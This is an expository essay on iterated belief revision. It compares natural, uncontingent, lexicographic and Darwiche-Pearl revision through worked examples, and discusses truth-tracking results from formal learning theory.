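Liberatore's remedy is to describe the shape under the truck with an input of the form "if P, then A", and the meowing with an input that holds in all cases. To accept "if P, then A", Bruno must come to believe A given P. The most plausible worlds where P and A are both true (PA-worlds) must then rank above every world where P is true and A is false (P¬A-worlds).

Liberatore extends natural revision to such inputs as follows:

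1. Find the first level that contains a P-world and the first level that contains a PA-world.
2. Remove the P¬A-worlds from those two levels and from any levels between them.
3. Put the removed worlds directly below that stretch of levels, in their old order.

Everything else stays where it was. If P is true in every world, this is ordinary natural revision by A.

*Uncontingent revision* follows the same steps, except that the stretch continues down to the *last* level that contains a PA-world. This puts every PA-world above every P¬A-world, so the person strongly believes A among the P-worlds. If P is true in every world, this is lexicographic revision by A.

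When Bruno believes only that his cat is outside, his order is [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]. Uncontingent revision changes it to one of these, depending on the input:

- "In all cases, y": [xy | ¬xy | x¬y | ¬x¬y]
- "If x, then y": [xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]

With "in all cases, y", the stretch covers both levels because the last y-world is on the lower one, so both ¬y-worlds go to the bottom. With "if x, then y", the only PA-world is xy, so the stretch is just the top level. If Bruno accepted the unrestricted input, he still believes y after the telephone call, which is the right answer for the meowing. If he accepted the conditional, he has no opinion about y, which is the right answer for the shape under the truck. Natural revision produces the lower order from both inputs.

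### The contingent context

Liberatore proves that natural revision by "if P, then A" gives the same order as uncontingent revision by "if Q, then A", where Q is true in exactly those P-worlds that are at least as plausible as the best PA-worlds. This is because the only Q-worlds where A is true are the best PA-worlds, so the last level with a QA-world is the first level with a PA-world, and both rules work on the same stretch of levels.

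Q is the *contingent context*, the set of circumstances to which natural revision implicitly restricts the input. When Bruno hears the meowing, the best world with meowing is on his top level, where the cat is outside, so that level is the context. He accepts "there was meowing" as if someone had told him "if the cat is outside, there was meowing".

The context has to take in less plausible worlds, one level at a time, until it contains a world where the input is true. If it were always limited to what the person currently believes, the person could never accept a surprise. Just before the telephone call, Bruno's order is [xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y], and he believes x and y. With those beliefs as the context, the news would become "if the cat is outside and y is true, then the cat is not outside", which no order can satisfy. The first worlds where the news is true are on the third level, so the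 context covers all four worlds.

Natural revision therefore restricts information most when it fits what the person already believes. It accepts the telephone call in all circumstances, exactly as lexicographic revision would, because the call contradicted what Bruno believed. The meowing contradicted nothing he believed, so natural revision accepts it only for the case where the cat is outside.

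Liberatore's result also answers Friedman and Halpern's complaint that Boutilier never said what kind of observation calls for natural revision. It is appropriate when the person accepts the input only for the most plausible circumstances that allow it. This condition is more demanding than the story of the shape suggests, because the context includes everything the person currently believes, whether or not it is related to the input.

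Suppose that Bruno also believes t, "my train is on time". Before he looks under the truck, his order has three levels. Both beliefs are true on the top level, exactly one is true on the second, and neither is true on the third:

[xyt, x¬yt | xy¬t, x¬y¬t, ¬xyt, ¬x¬yt | ¬xy¬t, ¬x¬y¬t]

He sees the shape and revises naturally by y, which splits only the top level. Then he hears that his train is late. The most plausible ¬t-worlds are xy¬t and x¬y¬t, which are still tied, so he no longer has an opinion about whether there is a cat under the truck, even though his own cat is still missing and the train has nothing to do with it. Changing the input to "if x, then y" doesn't help, since x was already true throughout the top level. Under natural revision, Bruno gives up y on learning that he was wrong about his train just as readily as he did in the four-world case, where he seemed to give it up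 because he had lost his reason for believing it.

Uncontingent revision by "if x, then y" avoids this. It gives

[xyt | xy¬t, ¬xyt, ¬x¬yt | x¬yt | x¬y¬t | ¬xy¬t, ¬x¬y¬t]

If the train is late, Bruno still believes that there is a cat under the truck, but if his cat is in the station, he has no opinion about whether there is one. Suppose he looks more closely and finds that the shape is a plastic bag. The most plausible ¬y-world is ¬x¬yt, so he concludes that his cat is not outside. With only four worlds, he would have gone on searching, because x¬y remained more plausible than both indoor worlds. In the larger order, uncontingent revision makes him hold the conditional so firmly that he gives up his belief that his cat is outside rather than the conditional.

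He can get all three answers right by accepting two narrower conditionals, "if the cat is outside and the train is on time, then y" and "if the cat is outside and the train is late, then y". Natural and uncontingent revision agree on these inputs, and both lead to

[xyt | x¬yt | xy¬t, ¬xyt, ¬x¬yt | x¬y¬t | ¬xy¬t, ¬x¬y¬t]

But while looking under a truck, Bruno would have to think about his train, and about every other belief of his that might turn out to be false. Distinguishing "y" from "if x, then y" is an improvement, but it doesn't by itself determine how widely a conditional should apply.

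### What minimal change leaves open

For a simple input, the AGM postulates fix the new top level, and minimal change then fixes the rest of the order. For a conditional, minimal change leaves a choice. Suppose that Bruno has no opinions at all and learns "if x, then y". He must put xy above x¬y, but the input gives him no information about the two worlds where his cat is not outside. He could leave them level with either of the others:

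[xy, ¬xy, ¬x¬y | x¬y]
[xy | x¬y, ¬xy, ¬x¬y]

Natural revision produces the upper order, and a rule that Liberatore calls *line-down revision* produces the lower one. Each breaks three ties, so counting the changed pairs doesn't show which is closer to the original. Neither set of changes contains the other, and Liberatore proves that no order accepting the conditional is strictly closer to the original than either of these.

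After natural revision, Bruno has ruled out one combination and has no opinion about where his cat is. After line-down revision, he believes that his cat is outside and that there is a cat under the truck, although he learned only what would be true if his cat were outside.

Liberatore chooses the upper order because of a principle called *naivety*, under which worlds remain as plausible as the available information allows. An input of the form "if P, then A" contradicts only the worlds where P is true and A is false. The worlds where P is false don't confirm the input, but they don't contradict it either, so they stay high in the order.

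To make this precise, Liberatore measures the strength of a world by which worlds lie strictly below it and which are no more plausible than it is. One order is at least as naive as another if each world where P is false is at least as strong in it. Natural revision is then the only rule that meets three conditions:

- It accepts the conditional by a minimal change.
- It keeps the old order among the PA-worlds, among the P¬A-worlds and among the worlds where P is false.
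- No other rule that meets the first two conditions is more naive.

Naivety without minimal change would lead Bruno to conclude too much. The order [¬xy, ¬x¬y | xy | x¬y] also accepts "if x, then y", and it is more naive than the result of natural revision because it puts both indoor worlds at the top. Bruno would then conclude from the conditional that his cat is not outside. Keeping the old order within each group matters too. The order [xy, ¬xy | x¬y, ¬x¬y] is another minimal change, but it separates two indoor worlds about which Bruno had learned nothing, and he would come to believe y outright.

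Naivety requires unknown possibilities to be as near the top of the order as they can be. This differs from treating them as equally plausible, since they could also be tied at the bottom. Liberatore doesn't claim that naivety is always sensible. For example, a treasure hunter learns that he will go bankrupt if there is no pot of gold at the end of the rainbow, if the Holy Grail is a myth, or if Santa Claus does not exist. None of these inputs contradicts the world in which all three exist and he stays solvent, so that world remains on the top level, though nothing has supported it.

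Liberatore argues for the principle mainly by noting that many revision methods already follow it. That explains why it is a natural way to extend the rule, but gives little reason to think the resulting beliefs are reasonable. A better reason, at least in Bruno's case, is that he should be able to learn a conditional without forming an opinion about whether its condition is true.

### Other ways to accept a conditional

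Boutilier worked on this problem with Goldszmidt soon after he proposed natural revision. In *Revision by Conditional Beliefs* (1993), they wanted to describe how a set of default rules changes and how one might learn new ones. Their method has two steps. If the person currently believes "if P, then not A", she first gives that up by raising the best PA-worlds to the level of the best P¬A-worlds. She then moves those P¬A-worlds to just below those PA-worlds.

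Chandler and Booth (2020), in *Revision by Conditionals*, object with a story about a light switch. A guest believes that the light in the bathroom next door is on, because the switch in her room is down. The owner tells her that if the light is on, the switch is up. She can see that the switch is down, so she should conclude that the light is off.

Write l for "the light is on" and u for "the switch is up", and suppose that she is surer of the switch than of the light. Boutilier and Goldszmidt's method changes her order like this:

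- At the start: [l¬u | ¬l¬u | ¬lu | lu]
- After she gives up "if l, then ¬u": [l¬u, lu | ¬l¬u | ¬lu]
- After she accepts "if l, then u": [lu | l¬u | ¬l¬u | ¬lu]

She now believes that the light is on and the switch is up, even though she is looking at a switch that is down. Chandler and Booth prove that a person who already believes the condition always ends up believing both parts of the conditional, so she can never use it to conclude that the condition is false.

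Their own proposal starts from the "if" of elementary logic, so the guest first revises by "the light is not on, or the switch is up". Under natural revision, this step isn't enough. The result is [¬l¬u | l¬u | ¬lu | lu], so she believes that the light is off, but if she then learned that it was on, she would still expect the switch to be down. Chandler and Booth show that, under mild conditions, lexicographic revision is the only rule for which this first step is always enough.

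In the second step, she changes as few further comparisons as possible while accepting the conditional and keeping the order among all the worlds where "not P, or A" is true. Chandler and Booth prove that exactly one order does this. For the guest it is [¬l¬u | ¬lu | lu | l¬u]. She believes that the light is off and the switch is down, and if she learned that the light was on, she would infer that the switch was up.

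Any rule for simple inputs can supply the first step. If that rule is natural revision, skipping the step doesn't change the outcome, which is the same as under Liberatore's extension. Liberatore therefore agrees with Chandler and Booth about what this version of the rule does, but disagrees with them about the reasons for it.

Chandler and Booth support their constraint with another example. Two small children, Akira and Bashir, have spent the night in a room with bunk beds. Both beds are unmade, so one of the parents believes they slept in different beds, but doesn't know who slept where. If it turned out they had shared a bed, he wouldn't know which one. He then learns that if Akira slept on top, Bashir did too. He should conclude that Akira slept below and Bashir on top, and he should still have no opinion about which bed they would have shared.

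Write a for "Akira slept on top" and b for "Bashir slept on top". The starting order is [a¬b, ¬ab | ab, ¬a¬b], and three ways of accepting "if a, then b" give different results:

- Natural revision: [¬ab | ab, ¬a¬b | a¬b]
- Line-down revision: [ab | a¬b, ¬ab | ¬a¬b]
- Boutilier and Goldszmidt's method: [¬ab, ab | a¬b | ¬a¬b]

Only natural revision gives the answers that Chandler and Booth want. Under line-down revision, the parent concludes that both children slept on top, and under Boutilier and Goldszmidt's method he no longer believes that they slept in different beds.

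Liberatore replies that an example can show that a method works in some cases, but not that it works in general. Chandler and Booth's constraint also treats a world where the condition is false as if it supported the conditional, when that world is irrelevant to it. This is a fair objection to deriving the rule from "not P, or A". But the bunk bed example gives a more concrete reason than naivety does for leaving the irrelevant worlds where they were.

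### Do both stories start from the same order?

The argument that no rule can handle both cat stories also depends on both having the same starting order, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. When Bruno sees the shape, he reasons that there would hardly be a cat here unless it was his own. The order [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y] doesn't reflect this, because it makes a cat under the truck exactly as plausible as no cat, wherever his own cat may be.

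We can add the missing expectation at the start by making one world slightly less plausible than the others, the world in which his cat is inside but there is a cat under the truck anyway. In ranks, ¬xy gets 1 and the other three worlds get 0. The inputs x, y and ¬x then lead to these opinions about y:

| Rule | Total ignorance | ¬xy at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural revision | no opinion | disbelieves y |
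| Restrained revision | believes y | disbelieves y |
| Lexicographic revision | believes y | believes y |
| Darwiche-Pearl operator | believes y | no opinion |

With the Darwiche-Pearl operator, the ranks in the right-hand column change as follows:

| World | Start | After x | After y | After ¬x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x¬y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ¬xy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ¬x¬y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

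If Bruno starts from total ignorance in the meowing story and from the adjusted ranks in the shape story, the same operator gives the right answer in both. He keeps his belief about the meowing and suspends judgement about the cat under the truck. So the two stories don't show that every rule must fail in one of them.

Natural revision now gets both wrong. In the adjusted version, Bruno concludes that there is no cat under the truck, because (CB) gives no weight to what he saw there. He should give some weight to having seen something that moved like a cat. Natural revision gave the right answer from total ignorance only because that order left out the expectation about the neighbourhood that made him rely on his own cat's being there.

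A defender of Liberatore's argument can reasonably reply that the station is in the same neighbourhood in both stories, so if stray cats are unlikely there, Bruno should be equally reluctant to expect meowing. Both stories would then start from the adjusted ranks. The Darwiche-Pearl operator would leave him undecided about the meowing too, and he would again need different answers from the same order and inputs.

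But in that case the inputs differ in firmness. Bruno heard the meowing clearly, whereas he only guessed that the shape was a cat. If he accepted the meowing with firmness 2 and the cat under the truck with firmness 1, then under Spohn's rule he would keep believing in the meowing and suspend judgement about the cat. The suspended judgement depends on an exact balance. If ¬xy started at rank 2, firmness 1 would leave him believing that there was no cat. The table therefore shows that we can't judge a rule by its result on a story until we have settled the starting order. It doesn't establish that the Darwiche-Pearl operator is the right rule.

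*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) takes up this question and characterises the starting orders appropriate for different methods of revision. Better starting orders may not always be enough. Booth and Chandler argue that the verdicts about Pam and Sam's party differ because of what a person takes to be evidence for what, and they think an order does not always determine this.

### Describing what Bruno learned

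Friedman and Halpern argue that one should describe a scenario before proposing postulates for it, including what it means for a person to believe something and what status her observations have. They sketch two scenarios. In the first, her observations are reliable and she knows whatever she observes, so she can never observe x and later observe ¬x.

In their second scenario, an observation comes with a certain strength, and the person weighs it against her existing beliefs. She may not come to believe it, in which case the success postulate fails. Natural revision fits neither scenario, because it allows later inputs to contradict earlier ones but always accepts the newest input, whatever its strength.

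Friedman and Halpern also suggest handling unreliable sensors by separating the reading, which the person observes reliably, from the state of the world it is supposed to indicate. The same distinction helps with the shape under the truck, because Bruno saw only that something was moving like a cat, not that it was a cat.

Let s mean "something is moving like a cat under the truck", and keep y for "there is a cat under the truck". Suppose that Bruno already believes that his cat is outside. If it is, he would take a moving shape for a cat, and if it isn't, he would have no opinion about the shape. The following order represents this:

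[xsy, x¬sy, x¬s¬y | xs¬y, ¬xsy, ¬xs¬y, ¬x¬sy, ¬x¬s¬y]

He now learns s and then ¬x. Natural revision by s moves only xsy to the top, so he believes that there is a cat under the truck. After the call, all four ¬x-worlds are tied, so he has no opinion about the cat, but he also has none about whether he saw anything move.

Lexicographic revision by s puts all four s-worlds above the others:

[xsy | xs¬y, ¬xsy, ¬xs¬y | x¬sy, x¬s¬y | ¬x¬sy, ¬x¬s¬y]

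The most plausible ¬x-worlds are now ¬xsy and ¬xs¬y. After the call, Bruno still believes that something was moving under the truck, but has no opinion on whether it was a cat. Restrained revision and the Darwiche-Pearl operator give the same beliefs, so all three rules handle both stories correctly, using simple inputs and no conditionals. Natural revision fails in both, because the movement under the truck is as much an observation as the meowing was.

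This version puts the connection between Bruno's cat and the shape into his order, whereas Liberatore puts it into the input. Either can work, but someone has to supply the connection in both. Putting it into the order lets Bruno report only what he saw, without deciding at that moment which of his other beliefs his conclusion relies on, but his order must already contain the right expectations about shapes and cats.

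In *Iterated Belief Revision* (2009), Stalnaker argued more generally that "little of substance can be said" about repeated revision unless one can represent *meta-information*, or information about one's sources. One of his examples uses two fair coins in closed boxes. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn retell it with named witnesses in *When is an example a counterexample?* (2013). Alice reports that coin 1 shows heads, and Bert reports that coin 2 does. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, then report tails, Carla for coin 1 and Dora for coin 2. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, reports that coin 1 shows heads.

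Elmer said nothing about coin 2, so one should go on trusting Dora and believe that coin 2 shows tails. But if Carla and Dora's reports count as a single input, "both coins show tails", then Elmer's report contradicts that input, and by (C2) one must respond to Elmer as if neither Carla nor Dora had spoken. One then returns to believing that both coins show heads, on the word of Bert, whom Dora had already corrected. Natural revision, restrained revision, lexicographic revision and the Darwiche-Pearl operator all give this result.

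The result changes if one takes in all five reports separately. Write HT for "coin 1 shows heads and coin 2 shows tails", and so on. From total ignorance, lexicographic revision then gives:

- After Alice: [HH, HT | TH, TT]
- After Bert: [HH | TH | HT | TT]
- After Carla: [TH | TT | HH | HT]
- After Dora: [TT | HT | TH | HH]
- After Elmer: [HT | HH | TT | TH]

One ends up believing, correctly, that coin 2 shows tails, and the Darwiche-Pearl operator leads to the same belief. Stalnaker noted that one might question whether simultaneous reports should count as a single input. The theory puts no constraint on this and cannot represent that two sources are independent.

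Pacuit and colleagues trace the failure to the order that lexicographic revision produces when the reports arrive in pairs. After Carla and Dora report, the order is [TT | HH | HT, TH]. Someone with this order who learned that coin 1 shows heads would expect coin 2 to show heads too, so they have in effect come to believe that the coins are linked. That could be reasonable if they had suspected some connection between the coins or the reports, but the story gives no reason to suspect one.

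They show that a probabilistic model can include the missing information. Each state in their model specifies how the coins lie and what every witness reports. If the reports are independent and the later ones are much more reliable, coin 2 very probably shows tails at the end. Under other assumptions about how the reports are connected, a person could reasonably change her mind about coin 2.

Stalnaker thinks that many supposed counterexamples to AGM disappear once the background information is stated, because they don't meet the conditions for applying the theory. Pacuit and colleagues are less satisfied with this, because AGM doesn't specify how to apply it to a concrete story, so there is no clear line between a counterexample to the theory and a mistake in using it.

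Liberatore's defence of natural revision faces the same difficulty. If every bad result counts as a misapplication, no story could count against the rule. Liberatore does better by stating in advance that the rule applies only when the person accepts the input just for current conditions. But seeing something move doesn't meet this condition, and neither does hearing a meow. The condition applies more naturally to a guess that relies on everything Bruno currently takes for granted, including the punctuality of his train.

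## Whether a conservative reviser finds the truth

Verdicts on a story like Bruno's depend on how one describes what he believed and what he learned. Another way to test a rule is to check whether a person who receives true information for as long as she likes ends up believing the truth. *The Learning Power of Belief Revision* (Kelly 1998) applied this test to the methods of Spohn, Boutilier, Darwiche and Pearl, and others. On a personal web page, Kelly calls it astounding that nobody had asked whether rules for rational belief revision are any good at finding true beliefs.

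Kelly found that small details of a rule make a large difference to what a person can learn with it. Strict forms of minimal change lead to what he calls *inductive amnesia*, where a person can predict the future only if she cannot remember the past. Nina Gierasimczuk later took a similar approach to compare natural revision with two rivals, and developed the results with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets. They announced the results in *Belief Revision as a Truth-Tracking Process* (2011) and gave the full proofs in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (2019).

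### Identification in the limit

A learning problem consists of the worlds a person considers possible and the *observables*, which are the statements she might receive as inputs. She receives one observable at a time, without end. For now, suppose that every input is true, and that every observable true in the actual world arrives at least once.

She *identifies a world in the limit* if, whenever that world is the actual one, it eventually becomes and remains the only world on the top level of her order, whatever sequence the inputs arrive in. A rule solves the problem if there is a starting order, or *prior*, from which a person who follows the rule identifies every world. Baltag and colleagues call a rule *universal* if it solves every problem that any method could solve.

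A reviser can reach the truth without knowing that she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* begins with an ornithologist who examines one raven after another to find out whether all ravens are black. She can believe that they are until she sees one that isn't. If they are all black, she is right from the start, although no number of black ravens proves it. Otherwise she changes her mind once and never changes it back. Natural revision solves this problem as long as she starts by ranking the all-black world as the most plausible.

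### The bag of marbles

Baltag and colleagues prove that natural revision is not universal with a problem that has only three worlds. A bag of marbles illustrates it. Ann knows that the bag contains only red marbles, only blue marbles, or both. She draws one marble at a time and puts it back. A red marble tells her p, "there are red marbles in the bag", and a blue one tells her q, "there are blue marbles in the bag". She never receives the negation of either statement. The worlds are

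u = only red (p is true, q is false)
t = only blue (q is true, p is false)
s = both colours (p and q are true)

If the bag contains only red marbles, Ann will keep receiving p. Both u and s are p-worlds, and natural revision never changes the order of two worlds when the input is true in both. So she can settle on u only if u started above s. For the same reason, t must start above s.

But then she can't find s. The most plausible p-world is u and the most plausible q-world is t, so drawing a red marble moves u to the top and drawing a blue one moves t there. The mixed bag, s, stays at the bottom, however many marbles of each colour she draws.

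*Elimination*, which logicians usually call conditioning, deletes every world where the input is false. It solves the problem, and so does lexicographic revision, which puts the worlds where the input is true above all the others. Here is what happens if Ann starts with u on top and draws red, blue and red:

| Rule | Start | Red | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural revision | [u \| t \| s] | [u \| t \| s] | [t \| u \| s] | [u \| t \| s] |
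| Lexicographic revision | [u \| t \| s] | [u \| s \| t] | [s \| t \| u] | [s \| u \| t] |
| Elimination | [u \| t \| s] | [u \| s] | [s] | [s] |

Under the last two rules, she believes after two draws that the bag contains both colours, and she never changes her mind again. Under natural revision, however, each draw leads her to believe that every marble in the bag has the colour she has just seen.

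The rules first differ at the first red marble, which confirms something Ann already believes. Natural revision therefore changes nothing. Lexicographic revision moves s above t, which doesn't change her beliefs yet but makes s the most plausible q-world by the time the blue marble comes. Baltag and colleagues identify natural revision's failure to change the order after an expected input as the main source of its weakness.

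The cycle is also an instance of (CB). After a red marble, Ann believes that there are no blue ones, so the next blue marble contradicts her beliefs and she responds as if she had never seen the red one. In the original counterexamples, the person had first accepted something false, but here both inputs are true and Ann still loses the earlier one. To find s, she has to retain two observations at once, which she can't do under natural revision.

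Restrained revision fails in the same way. It differs from natural revision only in breaking ties, and s isn't tied with anything, because u and t must both start above it. So a rule can satisfy all the Darwiche-Pearl postulates and Independence and still leave Ann switching between two false beliefs forever.

The Darwiche-Pearl operator is a good illustration of Kelly's point about details. It adds 1 to the rank of every world where the input is false. Suppose that u and t start at rank 0 and s at rank 1, and that Ann draws one red marble and then only blue ones. The first two draws change the ranks as follows, with a variant of the operator that adds 2 for comparison:

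| World | Adding 1 | Adding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| u (only red) | 0 → 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 → 2 |
| t (only blue) | 0 → 1 → 0 | 0 → 2 → 1 |
| s (both) | 1 → 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 → 0 |

If the operator adds 2, Ann finds the truth at once. If it adds 1, t and s are tied, and more blue marbles never separate them. A second red marble would, but the definition of identification allows that none may come. No other whole-number starting ranks solve the problem either when the operator adds 1.

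### How much the stronger rules can learn

Baltag and colleagues prove that elimination and lexicographic revision are both universal when all inputs are true. The proof constructs a suitable prior for each problem. Roughly, each world gets a finite set of observables that is good evidence for it, and the prior ranks that world above any other that fits the same evidence. In the bag example, the evidence for u is p alone. The mixed bag, s, also fits that evidence, so the prior ranks u above s.

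Some of these priors are strange. Suppose someone has written down a whole number, and every input has the form "the number is at most k". A person can learn the number by always guessing the largest one that fits what she has heard. If the number is 7, she will eventually hear "at most 7" and guess 7 from then on. To get these guesses from a plausibility order, she must rank every number as less plausible than the next larger one, so her order has no top level before the first input.

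She would fail if her order had a top level. If 3 were at that level and the number were 7, every true input would also be true of 3, so no input could exclude 3. The same is true of any rule that leaves a person's beliefs alone when an input agrees with them, as AGM requires. So if every order must have a top level, no AGM rule is universal. However, the other rules fail only when there are infinitely many worlds, while natural revision can fail with three.

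### Problems that natural revision solves

In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Edoardo Baccini, Zoé Christoff, Gierasimczuk and Rineke Verbrugge look for problems that natural revision can still solve. Their first result concerns *finitely identifiable* problems, in which a person could wait, make a single guess and be certain it is right. This is possible exactly when each world has a finite set of observables that are all true there but not all true in any other world. The bag of marbles is not finitely identifiable, because everything Ann can observe when the bag contains only red marbles is also true of the mixed bag.

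Natural revision solves every finitely identifiable problem if the person starts with all the worlds tied. The actual world then starts on the top level and stays there, because every input is true in it, so it is always among the most plausible worlds where the input is true. A world where some input is false drops below it. That world can't return to the top, because natural revision raises only the most plausible worlds where the input is true, and the actual world is always more plausible than the dropped one. Once the finite set of observables that identifies the actual world has arrived, every other world has dropped, and the actual world remains alone on top.

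The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The ravens problem is not finitely identifiable either, because black ravens exist in both worlds, but natural revision still solves it. Nobody yet knows exactly which problems natural revision can solve.

A second result follows from the first. Suppose there are finitely many worlds and the negation of every observable statement is also observable. Then any two worlds differ on some observable, so for each rival of a given world we can pick an observable that is true in that world and false in the rival. These observables form a finite set that fits only that world, so the problem is finitely identifiable. Natural revision would therefore work for Ann if she started without an opinion and could also receive the negations of p and q, "there are *no* red marbles in the bag" and "there are *no* blue marbles in the bag", whenever they were true.

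This argument fails when there are infinitely many worlds, because a person may need infinitely many observables to exclude every rival. Gierasimczuk proved that natural revision fails on some of these problems whatever the prior, even when negations are observable. Baltag and colleagues try to show the same failure with only four worlds, but they leave the negations out of their list of observables. With the negations added, their example has the same structure as Bruno's four worlds, and natural revision solves it from a flat prior, in which all worlds are tied.

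### Which priors work

A rule that succeeds from one special prior may be of little use to someone who has a different one. For problems with finitely many worlds, Baccini and colleagues work out which priors allow natural revision to succeed. Say that an observable *favours* a world w if it is true in w and w is among the most plausible worlds where it is true. A prior works if and only if, for every world w,

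- some observable favours w, and
- for each other world tied with w, some observable that favours w is false there.

The first condition brings the actual world to the top, and it stays there as long as the inputs are true. The second separates it from the other worlds that rose to the top with it. In the marble problem, no prior satisfies both conditions for all three worlds.

Suppose Bruno can receive x, ¬x, y and ¬y as inputs. There are 75 ways to rank the four worlds, and only the flat prior works. For example, suppose his prior is [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y] and the actual world is ¬xy. The observable ¬x favours ¬xy but doesn't separate it from ¬x¬y, with which it is tied. The observable y would separate them, but it favours xy. So if Bruno hears the meowing once, and after that hears only that the cat is not outside, he will never again have an opinion about the meowing. He ended up the same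 way in the original story, but here all his inputs are true.

Under lexicographic revision or elimination, all 75 priors work here, because the true inputs together leave only one world. Baccini and colleagues show that a prior works for one rule exactly when it works for the other, even when there are infinitely many worlds or some worlds are incomparable.

Whether natural revision finds the truth depends largely on how informative each input is. It can fail when each input describes only part of the world. If Bruno could also receive a complete description, such as "the cat is not outside and there was meowing", every prior would work under natural revision too, because each world would have an observable that is true in no other world.

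### When some inputs are false

People make mistakes, so Baltag and colleagues also consider *fair* sequences of inputs, which may contain finitely many errors as long as the source later corrects each one by supplying its negation. Every observable truth must still appear at least once.

Elimination is useless here because a single false input deletes the actual world, and nothing brings it back. Lexicographic revision still solves every problem in which negations are observable, because a correction removes every trace of the error. It ranks two worlds by the newest input on which they differ. Two worlds that differ on p also differ on ¬p, so once ¬p has arrived, the earlier p can no longer decide how they rank.

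Natural revision can fail even from the flat prior, as it does in Bruno's story. If the employee keeps repeating that the cat is not outside and Bruno hears nothing else, the sequence is fair, but Bruno never regains his belief about the meowing.

Hearing the meowing once more would be enough to put that right. But further errors can leave Bruno in a state that no amount of true information repairs. Suppose again that the cat is not outside and that there was meowing. Bruno starts from total ignorance and receives five inputs, of which the second and third are false:

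- "The cat is not outside": [¬xy, ¬x¬y | xy, x¬y]
- "There was no meowing": [¬x¬y | ¬xy | xy, x¬y]
- "The cat is outside": [xy, x¬y | ¬x¬y | ¬xy]
- "The cat is not outside": [¬x¬y | xy, x¬y | ¬xy]
- "There was meowing": [xy | ¬x¬y | x¬y | ¬xy]

The last two inputs correct both errors. If Bruno keeps receiving these two true statements in turn, he will alternate forever between believing that the cat is inside and there was no meowing, and believing that the cat is outside and there was meowing. The actual world, ¬xy, remains at the bottom. He is now in the same position as Ann with her marbles, because two worlds are above the actual one and each true input fits one of them.

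Baccini and colleagues conclude that once errors can occur, natural revision no longer solves every finite problem with observable negations. The flat prior was the only candidate for Bruno's four worlds, and it fails. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023) had already pointed out that the rule is sensitive to errors in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, a study of people who systematically misinterpret some of what they observe. It is still an open question which priors, if any, protect a person from errors in other problems.

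### The rule or the prior

When a person using natural revision fails to find the truth, one could blame her prior rather than the rule. This defence has some force, since no rule in this comparison succeeds from every prior. Even under lexicographic revision, Ann will never settle on the red bag if she starts with the mixed bag on top. The objection that natural revision needs a suitable prior therefore also applies to its rivals.

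For the marbles, however, no prior is suitable. One could blame the inputs instead, since natural revision would give the right answer if Ann, after drawing both colours, revised by "there are red marbles and there are blue marbles". But she would need a separate memory of her draws to produce this input, and a rule for iterated revision was meant to let the order store that information.

Bruno's problem has a suitable prior, so the defence applies, but the defence undermines Boutilier's case for conservatism. Changing the order as little as possible was meant to protect opinions that a person had taken trouble to acquire. With Bruno's four worlds and simple inputs, natural revision guarantees success only to someone who has no opinions to protect. For that person it also has little advantage over elimination. If all worlds start out tied and all inputs are true, the two rules lead to the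 same beliefs at every stage, because the top level under natural revision always consists of the worlds that fit every input so far, and elimination keeps those same worlds. Unlike elimination, natural revision can recover from an error, but not reliably.

A different reply is that finding the truth in the long run is the wrong standard for rational belief. Genin and Kelly (2015), in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, discuss whether reliability can justify the norms of theory change. Reliability clearly can't be the whole of rationality. Identification in the limit has no deadline, so a person could store up her first million inputs, believe whatever she liked in the meantime, then revise by all of them lexicographically, and still meet this standard. The standard also treats all problems alike, so a rule could fail because of a contrived problem that nobody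 will ever face.

This shows that passing the test is not enough, and that some failures don't matter much. The failure in the marble example does matter, though. The example has three worlds and two kinds of observation, and the rule goes wrong at the second draw, when Ann sees a blue marble and concludes that the bag contains no red ones, even though she has just drawn one. That conclusion is unreasonable even if one doesn't care about the infinite long run.

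Natural revision also saves few changes in the short run, again counted as changed pairs in the order. If Ann starts from [u | t | s] and draws red and then blue, natural revision changes two pairs in total and lexicographic revision changes six. After that, both rules change two pairs whenever the colour differs from that of the previous draw and none when it is the same, so the difference stays at four however long she continues. But under natural revision her beliefs change every time the colour does, whereas under lexicographic revision they stay the same from the second draw onwards.
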